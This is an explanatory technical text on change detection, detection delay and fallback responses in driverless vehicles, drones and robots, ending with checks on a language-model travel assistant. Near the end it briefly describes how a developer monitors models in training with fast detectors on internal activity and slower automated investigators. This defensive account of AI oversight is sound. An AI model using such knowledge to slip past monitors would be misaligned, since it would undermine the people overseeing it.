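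Both proofs assume that the observations are independent and that the engineers know f₀ and f₁. They can estimate f₀ from ordinary driving, but f₁ depends on what has gone wrong.

### Detection within the window

An expected delay of 1.2 seconds does not ensure that the alarm comes within the bus's 1.3 seconds, because the delay varies from one fog bank to the next. With the same scores and threshold, a normal approximation gives a probability of only about 60% that the alarm comes in time. Reaching 99% would take about 2.5 seconds. CUSUM is optimal here for expected delay, but a response window requires a high probability of detection by a deadline.

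Moustakides (2014), in *Multiple optimality properties of the Shewhart test*, points out that the classical criteria put no hard limit on the delay. He replaces Lorden's expected delay with the worst-case probability of an alarm within m observations of the change, and solves the problem for m = 1. The best rule is then the *Shewhart test*, which compares the latest observation's likelihood ratio with a fixed threshold and ignores earlier observations. It can ignore them because only the first observation after the change counts, and everything earlier comes from before the change. This again means raising an alarm on every high score, but with a much stricter threshold. The test also works well for very large changes. For a shift of 6.2 standard deviations and one false alarm in 1,000 observations, it coincides with CUSUM and has a worst-case average delay of 1.001 observations.

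Tajer and Heydari extend this to longer windows. For a window of two observations, their rule uses

Lₙ + LₙLₙ₋₁,

where L is the likelihood ratio f₁/f₀. The first term is the evidence that the change came with the latest observation, and the second is the evidence that it came one earlier. The rule ignores anything older, because an alarm for an older change would already be late. Its threshold also varies with the recent evidence. In simulations with the same shift of one standard deviation, they recorded how often each rule detected the change within two observations, taking the worst of five starting times:

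| Average run length | Tajer and Heydari's rule | Shewhart | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| **About 20** | 45.5% | 45.2% | 43.2% |
| **About 100** | 19.2% | 17.6% | 9.9% |

When frequent false alarms are acceptable, the choice of rule hardly matters. At the lower false alarm rate, CUSUM detects the change in time about half as often as the rule designed for the window, and even the simple Shewhart test does better than CUSUM. But the best rule still misses the deadline four times out of five, because two observations don't provide enough evidence.

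Tajer and Heydari also show how long the window has to be. If it exceeds log(average run length)/D by a fixed proportion, the probability of detection approaches 1 as false alarms become rarer. CUSUM's expected delay has the same expression, so for the bus the limit is 37 pictures. The bus has 39, which is barely above the limit, and the probability approaches 1 slowly there. This is consistent with the 60%.

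### Fixed deadlines in satellite navigation

Satellite navigation has long used such deadlines. Aviation standards set a *time to alert*, within which a receiver must warn its user that the position may be wrong. *Performance Bounds for Finite Moving Average Change Detection Applied to GNSS* (Egea-Roca, Seco-Granados and colleagues, 2017) applies the idea to receivers on the ground, where signals reflected from buildings can cause large errors. It counts any alarm after the deadline as a miss.

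Their rule adds up the last m values of ℓ, where m is the number of observations that fit into the time allowed, and raises an alarm if the sum S reaches a threshold h. They prove two simple bounds:

probability of a miss ≤ P₁(S < h)

probability of a false alarm in N observations ≤ 1 − P₀(S < h)ᴺ,

where P₁ applies after the change and P₀ before it. An engineer can choose h from the second bound and read off the miss rate from the first.

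For the bus, m is 39. Allowing a 0.1% chance of a false alarm in any hour, or 108,000 pictures, gives h = 15.6. The bus then detects fog in time in at least 73% of cases. To guarantee 99%, it would need a window of 64 pictures, or 2.1 seconds. Alternatively, the engineers could keep the 1.3 seconds and improve the detector until fog raised the average score by 1.27 standard deviations instead of 1. An AUROC would not give them this target for the single-picture detector.

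CUSUM can give a similar guarantee on false alarms. *Practical properties of the CUSUM process* (2025) bounds the probability of a false alarm in n observations by (n + 1)e⁻ᵇ. For an hour of pictures and b = 18.5, the bound is also 0.1%, and CUSUM detects about 60% of changes in time. Some of the moving sum's advantage comes from its tighter bound, which allows a lower threshold, rather than from the rule itself. Egea-Roca and colleagues consider a tight bound important because a loose one reduces a system's availability unnecessarily.

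They limit the probability of a false alarm in a fixed period because that probability can be high even when the average run length is long. A monitor that raised a false alarm in the first minute of half its journeys, and otherwise ran for 2,000 hours without one, would have an average run length of 1,000 hours, but passengers would find it unbearable. *Detecting an Intermittent Change of Unknown Duration* (2022) likewise finds that limiting the probability of a false alarm within a short stretch, given none before it, is stricter than requiring a long average run.

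Fog can also lift before the monitor reacts. *Online change-point detection for a transient change* notes that expected delay means little for such temporary changes, because the monitor can miss them altogether. Egea-Roca and colleagues treat a change shorter than the time to alert as less dangerous. This is reasonable for a brief error in position, but less so for the bus, because a one-second patch of fog can hide a lorry.

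All the probabilities for the bus assume that the pictures are independent. Thirty-nine pictures taken in 1.3 seconds show almost the same stretch of road and contain less evidence than 39 unrelated ones, so the real bus would do worse than these probabilities suggest.

### DC-MMD on driving data

Guo and Su designed their monitor, DC-MMD, for streams that are correlated and change in unknown ways. It watches the errors of the software that predicts other vehicles' paths, and it doesn't need f₁. Instead of single errors, it looks at pairs of successive errors, so it can react to a change in how the errors follow one another as well as in their size. It collects the pairs in blocks of 50 steps and measures how far each block's distribution lies from that of ordinary driving. The measure, *maximum mean discrepancy*, compares two sets of data without assuming a bell curve or any other shape.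 The monitor subtracts a fixed offset of 0.05 from this distance D and adds the rest to a CUSUM total:

Wₖ = max(0, Wₖ₋₁ + Dₖ − 0.05).

The offset is the average distance for blocks of ordinary driving, so the total should grow after a lasting change but not during routine switching between low and high errors.

Guo and Su tested it on recordings of traffic on American motorways (NGSIM), in Boston and Singapore (nuScenes) and on crowded roads in Beijing (ApolloScape). They created the changes by moving the recorded paths of vehicles by an average of 0.5 metres and at most 1 metre, while keeping speeds and accelerations plausible. This raised the average prediction error from 1.17 to 2.89. Because they chose when each change began, they could measure the delay exactly.

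At matched false alarm rates, DC-MMD detected changes with 15 to 35% less delay than the strongest sequential method tested. In one test, its average delay was 17.5 steps, compared with 26.9 for Mode-CUSUM, a version of CUSUM with separate thresholds for the low and high levels. When the errors had more extreme values than a normal distribution would produce, the delays rose to 20.7 steps for DC-MMD and 34.4 for Mode-CUSUM.

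The percentages are more useful than the delays. The published algorithm makes a decision only at the end of each 50-step block, which is hard to reconcile with a worst-case average of 17.5 steps. The paper also gives the mean time to a false alarm in that test as about 2, without a unit. A vehicle can't calculate a forecast's error until the other vehicles have moved, so this wait must be added to the delay.

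Robust CUSUM, a simpler rule that assumes a minimum size of shift, came just as close when its designers guessed the change correctly. In a test with an unknown change, it took 16.4 steps, compared with 16.7 for DC-MMD. Guo and Su recommend their method for cases where engineers can't calibrate the shift beforehand, but engineers often can when there is a written limit. For example, the bus's engineers could record scores at a visibility of just under 150 metres and use those for f₁.

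### Lag in robot failure detectors

The researchers in the driving study knew when each change began, but robots fail on their own, so someone has to work out afterwards when each failure began. Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, did this for *vision-language-action models*, which control a robot from camera images and a written instruction. Their detector is a small network that takes the model's internal values and gives a failure score at each step. They trained it only on whether each attempt succeeded or failed, not on when failures began. They set the alarm threshold, which varies over the attempt, using successful attempts and a permitted false alarm rate of 15, 20 or 25% per attempt.

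They measured timing on ten simulated household tasks, such as putting a mug in a microwave, and kept three out of training. GPT-5.2 watched the video of each failed attempt and marked the first irreversible mistake. Four machine learning researchers checked its answers for 76 failures and agreed in 90.7% of their ratings. The researchers saw GPT-5.2's answer before giving their own, which may have made them more likely to agree.

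The study defines lag as

(1/n) Σ (time of failure − time of alarm) / length of attempt,

summed over the n failures that the detector caught. A positive value means an early alarm. On the unfamiliar tasks with a robot model called OpenVLA, the new detector's lag was +0.019, and that of an earlier detector, SAFE-MLP, was −0.272. In an attempt of 300 steps, these are about 6 steps early and 82 steps late. With another model, π₀, the figures were +0.052 and −0.052. Park and colleagues blame SAFE-MLP's delay on its training, which gives more weight to later steps whether or not the failure has already happened.

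The new detector was also more accurate, so the comparison probably favours the right one. But a lag calculated only on detected failures can flatter a monitor, because the failures it misses drop out of the average. In this invented example, both monitors catch the same 60 easy failures in 0.5 seconds. Monitor B also catches 35 harder ones, each in 3 seconds:

| | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
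| **Failures detected, out of 100** | 60 | 95 |
| **Average delay when detected** | 0.5 s | 1.4 s |
| **Share of all failures detected within 4 s** | 60% | 95% |

Monitor B is at least as good as A on every failure, even though A looks almost three times as fast. Only the last row corresponds to a response window. Park and colleagues report each lag beside the *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes with no false alarm. Readers can't work out from these two figures how many failures the lag leaves out.

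Early and late alarms also cancel out, so if half come 90 steps early and half come 90 steps late, the average lag is zero. Some of the early alarms may be luck, because a detector that raises false alarms in up to a quarter of successful attempts will also raise some in failed attempts before anything has gone wrong.

The study's *time-weighted accuracy* avoids the first problem by dividing by all failures, so a miss scores zero. But it measures time from the start of the attempt. If a robot drops a cup 40% of the way through, an alarm at 42% scores 0.58, but an alarm at 10%, when the robot was doing fine, scores 0.90. On the unfamiliar tasks with OpenVLA, the new detector scored 0.663 and SAFE-MLP scored 0.590. Half of each score came from successful attempts that raised no alarm.

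Many evaluations don't measure detection delay. In *Foresight*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested a failure detector on simulated household tasks that averaged 8,557 steps. The detector reached a balanced accuracy of 78%, compared with 64% for the best earlier method. They had no record of when each failure began, so they counted an alarm at any step of a failed attempt as a success, even at the very end. Each check took 184 milliseconds on a powerful NVIDIA H200 graphics processor, but this doesn't show how many checks pass between a failure and the alarm.

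A failure detector's lag is measured from the failure, so it leaves out the part of the response window between an out-of-bounds input and the failure it causes. For example, a robot arm with a weight limit of 1 kilogram crosses that limit when it lifts a 2-kilogram bottle, but it may not drop the bottle until ten seconds later. A detector with zero lag would raise its alarm as the bottle fell, so its detection delay, measured from the crossing, would be ten seconds.

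## Responding after the alarm

After an alarm, a system can continue more cautiously, switch to a simpler controller, ask a person or stop. Engineers have to decide beforehand which response suits each kind of alarm, because any of them can fail even when the alarm was correct and early. Hodge and colleagues recommend a written strategy for acting immediately, assessing the alarm's impact and fixing its cause.

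### What each fallback needs

Continuing with caution works if the danger decreases as the system slows down, as it does in fog. If its cameras can see 100 metres, the driverless bus can stop within that distance from 60 km/h, but not from 90. The engineers still need evidence that the cameras work in that fog at that speed, so the slower mode needs its own written limits. On a flooded road, slowing down gives a car more time to examine the water, but doesn't prevent the car from floating if the water is deep enough.

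A simpler backup controller must be able to recover from whatever state the main controller leaves the vehicle in. If the backup can return a bus to the middle of the lane from at most 1 metre away, switching to it at 2 metres is too late. The backup also needs sensors that the out-of-bounds condition hasn't impaired. If it relied on the same cameras as the main controller, it would steer no better in fog, however carefully engineers had verified its code.

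Stopping requires enough distance, a suitable place and a way to start again. An aeroplane can't stop in the air, and a hovering drone drains its battery. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith argues that the standard definition of a "minimal risk condition" (also known as a mitigated risk condition) should include a minimum level of safety. He says a vehicle arguably belongs in a lower category of automation if it simply pauses in a traffic lane where a human driver would not.

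Asking a person takes the longest and depends on the most things, because somebody has to be free, see enough of the situation to judge it, and answer in time. UN Regulation No. 157 allows a driver in the vehicle at least 10 seconds to respond. A remote helper may be dealing with another vehicle, so the system also needs a fallback for when nobody answers. If no remote specialist responds, for whatever reason, Aurora's driverless trucks have to stay safe by themselves, for example by pulling off the freeway (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information*).

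Interiano was replying to US Senator Edward Markey, who had asked seven companies for the average and worst-case time from a vehicle's request until a person starts to help. His office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*, mostly gives only the one-way delay of the data link. May Mobility gave a typical delay of 100 to 140 milliseconds and a worst case of 500. The robotaxi company Waymo gave 150 milliseconds for helpers in the United States and 250 for those abroad. At 25 metres per second, a vehicle travels about 6 metres in 250 milliseconds. The request may also wait before anyone sees it, and the person then needs far longer than the link delay to look at the scene and decide.

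A remote helper's answer can also be wrong. All the companies told the senator that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, but the report cites a federal investigation that found a Waymo vehicle had passed a school bus that had its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote helper.

### Run-time assurance and TaxiNet

Engineers can verify a simple controller far more thoroughly than a neural network. *Run-time assurance* therefore lets the network do the normal work while simpler components limit what it can do. ASTM F3269, a standard first published in 2017 for drones, describes this arrangement. A monitor checks whether the aircraft is about to break a safety limit. If it is, a switch transfers control from the network to a recovery function, such as a controller that brakes or lands. The safety argument then depends on the monitor, the switch and the recovery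 function.

This matters in aviation because developers must show that their software does what its requirements state and nothing else. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) explains that nothing in a network's code can be traced to a requirement in the usual way. One aim of the standard is to let developers change the network without having the whole aircraft recertified.

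Cofer's team at Collins Aerospace demonstrated the idea on TaxiNet, a network that estimates an aircraft's position relative to the centreline from camera images, so that the aircraft can steer itself along a runway or taxiway. The aircraft had to stay on the paved surface, but it also had to avoid stopping on the runway unnecessarily. Three monitors estimated its sideways distance from the centreline without using the network:

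| Monitor | How it estimates the distance | When the system uses it |
|---|---|---|
| **Satellite navigation** | Adds up the measured velocity | Normally |
| **Computer vision** | Finds the painted line by its edges and pattern | When satellite navigation is unavailable or less accurate |
| **Inertial** | Adds up the measured acceleration | When neither of the others is available |

The inertial monitor is the last resort because its errors grow quickly. If its acceleration reading is off by a constant 0.01 metres per second squared, its position estimate is off by 2 metres after 20 seconds and 18 metres after a minute. The system therefore starts it from the other monitors' best estimate.

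A component called the contingency manager uses the chosen estimate to command normal speed, slow speed or a halt. It must account for where the aircraft would stop as well as where it is now. Suppose an aircraft that must stay within 8 metres of the centreline is 6 metres away and heading outwards at 5°. If it brakes at 2 metres per second squared from 10 metres per second, it takes 25 metres to stop and drifts another 2.2 metres outwards, which puts it over the limit. From 5 metres per second, it stops in about 6 metres and drifts only 0.5 metres. Slowing down early gives the network time to correct its estimate, and the aircraft may not need to halt. A fourth monitor checks whether the camera images resemble the training data, which helps determine when to resume normal taxiing.

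To produce a defect, the team trained one version of the network only on morning images and ran it at 16:00. They trained another only on afternoon images and ran it at noon. Both versions therefore received out-of-distribution inputs. In both cases the monitors intervened to keep the aircraft safe, and in the noon run the commands to slow or halt were based on the predicted distance to the centreline.

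Cofer gives no detection delays or success rates, so the demonstration shows only that the mechanism can work. The defect was also easy for the monitors to detect, because changing light doesn't affect satellite navigation. A harder trial would have combined the poorly trained network with a loss of satellite signals. The system would then have relied on a vision monitor that also depends on the light and an inertial estimate that becomes less accurate over time.

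More generally, Cofer questions whether engineers can always define a monitor and a backup that are easier to verify than the network. They can when the safety limit is a position on a runway, but this is much harder when the limit involves something only a network can recognise, such as a person on a landing pad.

### Choosing between fallbacks in flight

NASA has tested a drone that chooses among several fallbacks. Ancel, Moore and colleagues, in *Testing a Run-Time Assurance Framework Coupled with Integrated Risk Mitigation Capabilities*, added monitors and a separate decision program to a drone with eight motors and an ordinary commercial autopilot. These are four of the conditions they monitored:

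| Condition | Limit | Fallback | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Poor satellite navigation** | 6 satellites, 10 m of position uncertainty | Land immediately | 1 |
| **Low battery** | 200 s of flight left | Land immediately | 1 |
| **Lost radio link to the pilot** | Signal pulse too short | Fly to an assigned landing point | 2 |
| **Obstacle nearby** | 15 m away | Hover | 3 |

If several alarms occur together, the drone takes the action with the highest priority. Another program first checks that the autopilot can carry it out. That program always permits an immediate landing. Hovering requires working navigation and velocity readings, and flying to a landing point also requires valid coordinates. A drone with poor navigation should therefore land where it is.

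Returning to normal operation also has conditions. The drone may resume its flight plan only with working navigation, a valid set of waypoints and the pilot's permission. Without conditions like these, a system near a limit could switch back and forth. If the bus stopped at 149 metres of visibility and set off again at 151, it might stop and start several times in one patch of fog, so its engineers could require 200 metres of visibility for a full minute before it moves.

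Ancel and colleagues first made 61 flights with their equipment disconnected from the autopilot, recording what the equipment would have done. They then made 54 flights in which its commands took effect. The test range was empty, so they loaded virtual buildings and crowds into the software. When the drone responded to a hazard, the pilot took over, flew past the hazard and restarted the automated flight, which allowed several trials in one flight.

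The tests were not meant to assess how the autopilot performed after it changed mode, so they leave out the last part of the response, which can be the longest. A drone that switches to landing mode at 30 metres and descends at 1.5 metres per second takes another 20 seconds to land. The program that checks whether an action is possible never refused one in flight, because every command it received was valid. The team had tested its refusals only in the laboratory.

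Some of the delays are part of the design. The software compares the drone's position with the obstacles twice a second. At 10 metres per second, the drone could fly 5 metres past the limit before the next check, which leaves 10 metres to stop. That requires braking at 5 metres per second squared even if the command takes effect at once. The software also treats the autopilot as failed only after more than 10 seconds without its regular "heartbeat" signal, and in that time a drone at the same speed would fly more than 100 metres.

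### Pairing a fast alarm with slow reasoning

A fixed table of fallbacks can't cover every situation. A large language model may be able to judge an unusual scene and choose a suitable response, but it can take several seconds to answer. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) describes AESOP, a system for robots that accounts for this delay.

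AESOP's fast stage uses a language model to convert a description of the scene into features, and compares them with features stored from ordinary operation. This takes a single pass through the model, while a written answer takes one pass for each word or part of a word. If the features differ too much from the stored ones, a second, slower language model decides whether the anomaly matters and which recovery plan to follow. Until it answers, the robot may make only movements that keep every recovery plan possible.

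Suppose a drone flies at 5 metres per second and has enough battery for 40 seconds when the alarm sounds. It could land on a rooftop pad 100 metres ahead or in a field 150 metres behind. If it flies on for 6 seconds while the model is running, the field is 180 metres away. Getting there takes 36 seconds and the drone has only 34 left, so it can no longer reach the field even before the model has answered. If it flies back 25 metres and hovers, both places are 125 metres away, or 25 seconds. It can then wait for an answer until 15 seconds after the alarm and still reach either one, assuming that hovering uses as much power as flying.

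The waiting time therefore limits how long the model can take to respond, and the engineers can calculate it. They also need a default choice for the fifteenth second, since a model running in a remote data centre may be slow or unreachable. In 2024 tests by Sinha and colleagues, the fast stage recognised anomalies better than GPT models asked to reason through each scene, even when the fast stage used a much smaller language model. Faster models have since shortened the wait, but the drone still needs a course to follow until the model responds.

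FORTRESS, which Ganai, Sinha and colleagues (2025) describe in *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning*, does the slow reasoning before the alarm. During normal operation, models that process both images and text identify possible failures and safe places for the robot to go. After an alarm, the robot only has to plan a path to one of those places while avoiding areas it classifies as unsafe. The researchers tested FORTRESS in simulation, on a real drone and in other settings. It classified dangers more accurately than slow reasoning models queried in real time.

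However, the prepared plan can be out of date. If the models review the surroundings every 20 seconds, a drone flying at 5 metres per second may be using a plan made 100 metres back, and people may since have walked onto the landing place. A fast check of the landing place is therefore still necessary after the alarm.

### The Waymo flood recall

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi came to a flooded stretch of road with a speed limit of 40 mph. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo submitted, the vehicle detected water that might be too deep to cross and "proceeded at reduced speed". Claims Journal's *Waymo Suspends Service in Atlanta as Robotaxis Stumped by Floods* (2026) reports that the flood swept the car into a creek in San Antonio.

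This would count as a success in a detector's accuracy score, because the car recognised the water. The failure was in the fallback, which had the car continue with caution when it needed to stop. According to the recall report, the defect is that on higher-speed roads the vehicle "may slow but not stop" when it detects such water.

The report doesn't give the distance at which the car detected the flood. At 40 mph, or 17.9 metres per second, braking at 3 metres per second squared takes 53 metres. A car that detected the water from 80 metres would have 1.5 seconds to decide whether to stop. Stopping for every puddle on a fast road would also be dangerous, so the car has to estimate the water's depth, which is difficult from a distance.

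On the day of the accident, Waymo restricted its service, using weather-related controls and map changes to keep its cars away from fast roads that might flood. Four days later, its safety board decided on a recall of 3,791 vehicles. The restrictions were an interim remedy. NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), a letter of 11 May, notes that the final remedy was still being developed and requires Waymo to describe it in an amended report.

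The interim remedy narrowed the operational design domain but didn't change how a car responds to deep water, so it could work only if Waymo knew about a flood risk before its cars arrived. In Atlanta that May, more than 2 inches of rain fell during rush hour, and an empty Waymo car got stuck in floodwater. FOX 5 Atlanta's *Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car* reports that this happened before the National Weather Service had issued any flood warning and before Waymo's own internal triggers took effect. Waymo told the Atlanta newspaper AJC (2026) that the recall's flood measures were already in place. A fleet-wide monitor, too, has a detection delay.

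At about 10:20 in the morning on 18 November, a Waymo car in San Francisco stopped in front of water spouting from manholes on Oak Street. It blocked one of the only passable lanes and made the traffic jam worse, according to *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026). Elsewhere in the city, a passenger said that his car had pulled over more than ten times in an hour and a half. The Machine Record, an incident registry, reports in *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service* (2026) that Waymo paused its service at around 11, and that it had tracked the storm and already reduced its fleet.

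The San Antonio and Oak Street cases show why the required response has to specify where a vehicle may stop as well as when. The car in San Antonio should have stopped and didn't. The car on Oak Street stopped but blocked a lane that other vehicles could use, and a test that only checked whether it stayed out of the water would have passed it. The two cases aren't a before-and-after comparison of Waymo's software, because the recall concerned higher-speed roads and Oak Street is a city street.

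Five days later, Waymo paused its Bay Area service again, this time before the bad weather arrived. ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026) attributes the pause to forecasts of severe storms, exceptionally high tides and official safety advice. A pause like this doesn't depend on any car recognising water. But it also takes cars off the many streets that stay dry, so a company can't use it for every shower. A sudden storm like Atlanta's might still arrive before the company can pause service.

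### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco and left many traffic signals dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote helper to confirm it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a "concentrated spike" in requests led to a backlog and delayed responses. According to Waymo's later testimony in The Voice of San Francisco, the cars coped well early in the power cut, and the helpers became overloaded as the evening went on.

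*San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes, based on Waymo's data. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, refers to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but there were probably fewer cars because one car can stop several times. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times, and stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes. The city's dispatchers called Waymo's emergency hotline 31 times, and KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that one wait lasted 53 minutes.

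The cars had correctly detected an unusual condition and requested help, as designed. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the cause appeared to be an "operational management failure", not a fault in the cars' software.

A simple calculation shows how such a backlog grows. Suppose ten operators take 30 seconds to answer each request, so together they clear 20 requests a minute. If 40 arrive each minute, the queue grows by 20 a minute. After 15 minutes, 300 requests are waiting, and the newest will wait another 15 minutes for an operator. In general, if a requests arrive each minute and the operators can clear c, the newest request after t minutes has to wait

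(a − c) × t / c minutes.

Now suppose each car has a response window of 90 seconds from its request to the answer. Answering takes 30 seconds, so a request can spend at most one minute in the queue. Only the 40 requests from the first minute of the surge meet that limit, about 7% of the 600 total. If requests fall to 10 a minute after the surge, delays continue for another 30 minutes while the operators clear the backlog.

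Testing vehicles one at a time can't reveal delays caused by other vehicles' requests. When one car asks for help and the operators are free, it gets an answer after 30 seconds. Testers could repeat that trial 1,000 times on different days and record a 100% success rate. The result would be correct for isolated requests, but a power cut makes hundreds of cars ask at once. Adding operators makes the delays start later but doesn't prevent them unless there are enough operators for the largest surge.

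Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) states that about 70 remote helpers were on duty at any time in February, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. If any helper could handle any request, and each request took 30 seconds (a figure assumed here for illustration), they could clear about 140 requests a minute. A queue would grow if each vehicle asked for help more than once every 21 minutes on average. That capacity may be ample on a normal day, but during a citywide power cut a car can meet several dark traffic signals on one trip.

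The real queue can grow faster than calculated, because a car waiting for an answer may block the cars behind it, which then send their own requests for help. Smith points out that some of the robotaxis in San Francisco were blocking one another, so operators may need to free particular cars first. That is difficult if the system treats every car as independent. Smith has also seen excess requests handled poorly elsewhere in the industry, and suggests that poor handling can cause longer delays than the shortage of helpers alone.

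If operators in the example answered the newest request first, about half the cars would get an answer within their window, compared with 7% if they answered the oldest first. The other cars would wait even longer, which is acceptable only if they have already reached a safe place. Operators could also give priority to cars that are blocking an ambulance or a junction. According to SFCTA, Waymo told the city that it had created a system for prioritising problems.

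Waymo's other remedy reduces the number of requests. Its director of product management told the hearing that the company can now inform the whole fleet of a regional power cut, so cars no longer need to request help with dark signals. In the example, no lasting queue would form if this reduced requests from 40 a minute to 10. But this only helps with power cuts, and a flood or an earthquake could also make many cars request help at once. During the November flood, the passenger whose car kept pulling over couldn't reach Waymo's support line and suspected that too many people were calling.

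Outsiders can't repeat the calculation with real numbers. At the March hearing, Waymo declined to disclose how long its cars had blocked traffic or how many remote operators it had for each vehicle, though it had published the worldwide totals two weeks earlier. All seven companies that Markey wrote to refused to disclose how often their vehicles send requests for help.

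## Language models and software agents

The company that runs the driverless buses also has an online assistant that uses a large language model to answer passengers' questions. The assistant can also look up bookings and pay small refunds, which makes it a *software agent*, a program that acts through other software. A passenger asks it how many travel-sickness tablets to give a six-year-old. The company wants the assistant to decline because nobody on its staff could vouch for the answer. Comparing the question with the model's training data wouldn't reveal that the question is out of bounds.

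A general-purpose model is trained on a large share of the public web, including many pages about medicines, so the question about medicines resembles its training data. A bus route that opened last week is missing from that data, yet the assistant should answer questions about it. The company also can't compare requests with the training data if the model's developer keeps it secret, as many do. Even a developer with full access would find few requests that are clearly unlike such a broad collection.

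### Limits for a general-purpose model

The company can instead write limits on what the assistant is for and what it may use:

| | Within the limits | A crossing |
|---|---|---|
| **Task** | Timetables, luggage, lost property, refunds up to €50 | A passenger asks for a child's dose of a medicine |
| **User** | Passengers asking about their own bookings | Someone asks where a former partner travelled last week |
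| **Language** | English and French, which staff have tested | A passenger writes in Basque, and the model could reply fluently |
| **Tools** | Timetable search, booking lookup, refund payment | The agent tries to cancel a scheduled bus |
| **Data sources** | The company's own timetable and booking records | The agent takes a departure time from a travel forum |
| **Surroundings** | During trials, a copy of the booking system with invented passengers | Someone connects the copy to the real payment system by mistake |

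Tools, users and refund amounts are easy to check. A program can compare a proposed refund with the €50 limit, and the name on a booking with the passenger's login, just as the range check for landing aircraft compared the roll with 10°. Deciding whether a message asks for medical advice takes another model, which will make mistakes. Checking a message's language is of intermediate difficulty, since a program can recognise French from a paragraph but not from "OK".

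A conversation can also go out of bounds gradually. A passenger might ask whether medicines are allowed in hand luggage, then which tablets help with travel sickness, and finally "And for a six-year-old?" If the company permits general travel advice but not advice on doses, the time limit runs from the third message. A monitor that checks each message separately would probably miss it, because it is harmless by itself.

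Another possible limit is the range of cases that people have already checked. *The Alignment Flywheel* (Malomgré and Simoens, 2026) describes a hospital assistant that drafts messages to patients. A separate component, the Safety Oracle, gives each draft a safety score and estimates how uncertain that score is. The hospital's software adds a second uncertainty, which is high if staff have audited few similar cases. In one example, a patient reports a possible side effect and asks whether to keep taking a new medicine. The hospital has audited little advice of this type, so the assistant can't send its draft and passes the case on for verification.

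This treats an input as out-of-bounds if it is unlike the cases the hospital has audited, rather than unlike the training data, and the hospital can check that from its own records. But a new service has audited almost nothing, so at first most cases go to staff. Malomgré and Simoens demonstrated the software on a stand-in for a clinical system, so the demonstration does not show how many cases a real hospital would have to review.

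### Four checks and their delays

An *input classifier* is usually a small model that reads the passenger's message and labels it as permitted or not. It is fast because it produces only a label. It doesn't check the main model's reply, so it could miss a case where an innocent message, such as "My bus was late, what am I owed?", leads the assistant to promise €500.

The main model can also decline or ask what the passenger means. This needs no extra component, and the model can use the whole conversation. But the company then relies on the component it wants to check, much as the bus relies on foggy cameras to estimate fog. Asking for clarification is sensible if a message could be within the limits. For example, a passenger who writes only "travel sickness tablets" may want to know whether the bus station sells them. The question completes the required response as long as the assistant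 states no dose and takes no action while it waits for a reply.

An *output classifier* checks the answer, so it can catch the €500 promise, but only after the model has generated that text. The last check runs before a *tool call*, the instruction an agent uses to operate other software. This check can be a set of fixed rules or a second language model that evaluates the action in context.

The delays in this table are assumptions for illustration. The main model starts writing 0.5 seconds after the input classifier finishes and produces 30 words a second. A refusal has 15 words and a full answer has 240.

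| Check | Delay for an acceptable request | Time at which it stops the tablet question |
|---|---|---|
| **Input classifier** | 0.1 s | 0.1 s |
| **Main model's refusal** | None | 1.1 s |
| **Output classifier on the full answer** | 0.2 s after the last word | 8.8 s |
| **Rules before a tool call** | 0.01 s per call | Not applicable |
| **Second language model before a tool call** | 2 s per call | Not applicable |

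The company can hide the first delay by running the input classifier while the main model starts. Delays before tool calls are harder to hide because each one holds up the next step. In a task with 30 calls, the second language model adds a minute, while the rules add 0.3 seconds. The company might therefore use rules alone for timetable searches and reserve the second language model for refunds.

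A deployed system could send only suspicious cases to a slow check. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes this arrangement for models in training. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word). They pass possible problems to slower automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any available reasoning. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring takes about 20% as much computing as the work it monitors, though the share varies widely between jobs.

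The company has to time such a cascade on out-of-bounds requests, not on ordinary traffic. If a fast check takes 0.05 seconds and 2% of requests go on to a 3-second check, the average time is 0.11 seconds. But out-of-bounds requests are much more likely than others to go on to the second check, and checking each one that does takes 3.05 seconds in total.

For a chatbot, a false alarm is a wrongful refusal, and even a low false-alarm rate can produce many. Suppose 200 of the 10,000 messages a travel assistant receives each day are out of bounds. A classifier that catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest refuses 180 messages correctly and 98 wrongly, so about a third of its refusals are mistakes. These mistakes would probably affect the same few passengers, such as those who ask whether they can keep insulin cool on a long journey.

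### Holding an answer or checking it as it streams

Chatbots usually display an answer while the model is still writing it. At the speeds above, a passenger starts reading at once and the last word appears after 8 seconds. If the company holds the answer for the output classifier, the screen stays empty for 8.2 seconds, but the passenger sees no unchecked text. The response window then lasts until the company releases the answer, just as a trading firm's window lasts until it submits the order it is checking.

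Alternatively, the software can check the text as it streams, for example after every 30 words. If the dose is the 100th word, it appears after 3.3 seconds. The next check starts at word 120, after 4 seconds, and finishes 0.2 seconds later. By then the dose has been on the screen for 0.9 seconds. The software can delete it, but the passenger may already have read it. If the assistant sends its answers to another program instead of a person, that program may already have acted on the dose.

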